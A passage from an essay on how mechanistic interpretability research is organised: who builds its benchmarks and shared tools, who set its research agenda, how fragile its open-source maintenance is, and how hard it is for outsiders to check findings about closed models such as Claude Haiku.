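Companies haven't used their position to keep unfavourable results out of the shared infrastructure. MIB and AxBench both reported poor results for SAEs, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all trained and published. Google helped fund MIB. Neuronpedia, which built much of its service around SAE features, includes AxBench among its releases. This is good evidence that academic groups can publish criticism and have it noticed, but weaker evidence about questions that nobody has built a benchmark for.

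Researchers also haven't agreed on how to define success. Lindsey and colleagues want tests in which researchers investigate a model trained to keep a secret, such as a hidden word or goal. They also suggest measuring how long it takes to find the correct explanation for a strange behaviour after noticing it. These tests would measure discovery, which MIB doesn't. Barez and colleagues propose another evaluation framework, with five dimensions, and write that the field's standards are still evolving.

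Nobody seems to have counted how many papers proposing new methods use MIB, SAEBench or AxBench, and how many use a private test. The count would be fairly easy to do and would show how much influence the benchmarks have in practice.

### A research agenda with 29 authors

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, is the closest thing the field has to a joint agenda. It has 29 authors from 19 organisations. Three were at Anthropic, two at Google DeepMind and six at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Many of the others worked at universities or small non-profit groups. The review covers social and political problems as well as technical ones.

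The paper's author list makes it difficult to argue that one or two companies set the agenda alone, but it doesn't show how much each author contributed. Apollo Research combined the authors' views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, so the people who did this had more control over the final text than most of the others. No one has measured whether researchers went on to work on the problems the paper lists.

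The review by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, only two of whom, Stella Biderman and Mor Geva, also worked on *Open Problems*. One author lists both Anthropic and MIT as affiliations, and none lists Google DeepMind. The review describes six broad approaches, including attempts to understand a model completely, work aimed at practical safety tasks, and studies of how mechanisms develop during training. Researchers outside the most prominent laboratories can therefore produce a major survey of the field with their own account of its priorities, although some of them will have learned the subject from the same tutorials and papers.

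### Open licences and the few people behind the code

Open-source licences limit how much control any developer has over a tool. NDIF releases NNsight and its server software under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. Researchers who disliked a decision by the Northeastern team could continue with their own version. People have already modified other shared interpretability software. Circuit-Diff, for example, uses a modified version of Anthropic's interface.

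By April 2026, other people had made 84 forks of NNsight and 16 of the NDIF server. Programmers often make forks just to suggest changes to the original project, so these counts don't measure how many groups run their own versions. Running a copy of the server also requires GPUs and staff.

For most of these tools, losing a maintainer is probably a more immediate risk than a maintainer abusing their position. TransformerLens has already had to replace a maintainer who stepped back. NDIF's team page lists five professors in charge of the grant, three software engineers and one other person. The engineers support both a widely used library and a national computing service, and the current grant ends in 2028.

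Building a tool on top of another saves work, but the new tool may break if the older one is no longer maintained. Murano has a general interface for connecting to models, but its only working implementation uses nnterp, which Dumas published as sole author. If nnterp stopped keeping up with Hugging Face's changes, the Darmstadt team would have to take over the work or write a replacement. Researchers using Murano might not know that their experiments depended on nnterp until something broke.

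Company funding creates a different kind of dependence. Anthropic pays for part of Neuronpedia and supplies some of its most prominent releases. The site's other funders, public code and public data make it less vulnerable to any one company's decisions. But if several of its main contributors lost interest in a method, Decode Research would have less new material to display and less reason to improve the site's tools for that method.

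### Findings on closed models

Open tools don't let outsiders check a finding about a model whose weights they can't access. In 2026, for example, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic found that an attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5 picks out the one foreign city in 98% of their sentences. Outsiders can't examine that head, but they can use the released HeadVis code to look for a similar one in Gemma. Finding one would make the original result more plausible, but failing to find one wouldn't refute it, because the two models may do the task differently.

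Checking the finding itself requires new runs of Haiku. A sceptic might want to try countries with less familiar cities, replace the cities with other kinds of odd item, or switch the head off to see whether the answers change. Small choices like these substantially changed the measured faithfulness of the IOI circuit when Miller and colleagues tested it. They could run those tests only because GPT-2 is open. Anthropic's staff would have to run the tests on Haiku.

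Some of the field's best-known findings, such as Anthropic's circuit-tracing case studies of Haiku, come from closed models. Other researchers may build on these results, or choose methods because of them, without being able to test them. This gives Anthropic an advantage, even though it has shared its software generously.

Larger open models should help outsiders test the methods on more interesting behaviour, but they won't settle claims about Claude. HeadVis already has a server that can handle live queries, so Anthropic could let approved researchers submit their own sentences and see which words the head attends to. This wouldn't require releasing Haiku's parameters. The researchers couldn't switch the head off, but they could check whether the 98% figure holds for sentences Anthropic didn't write.
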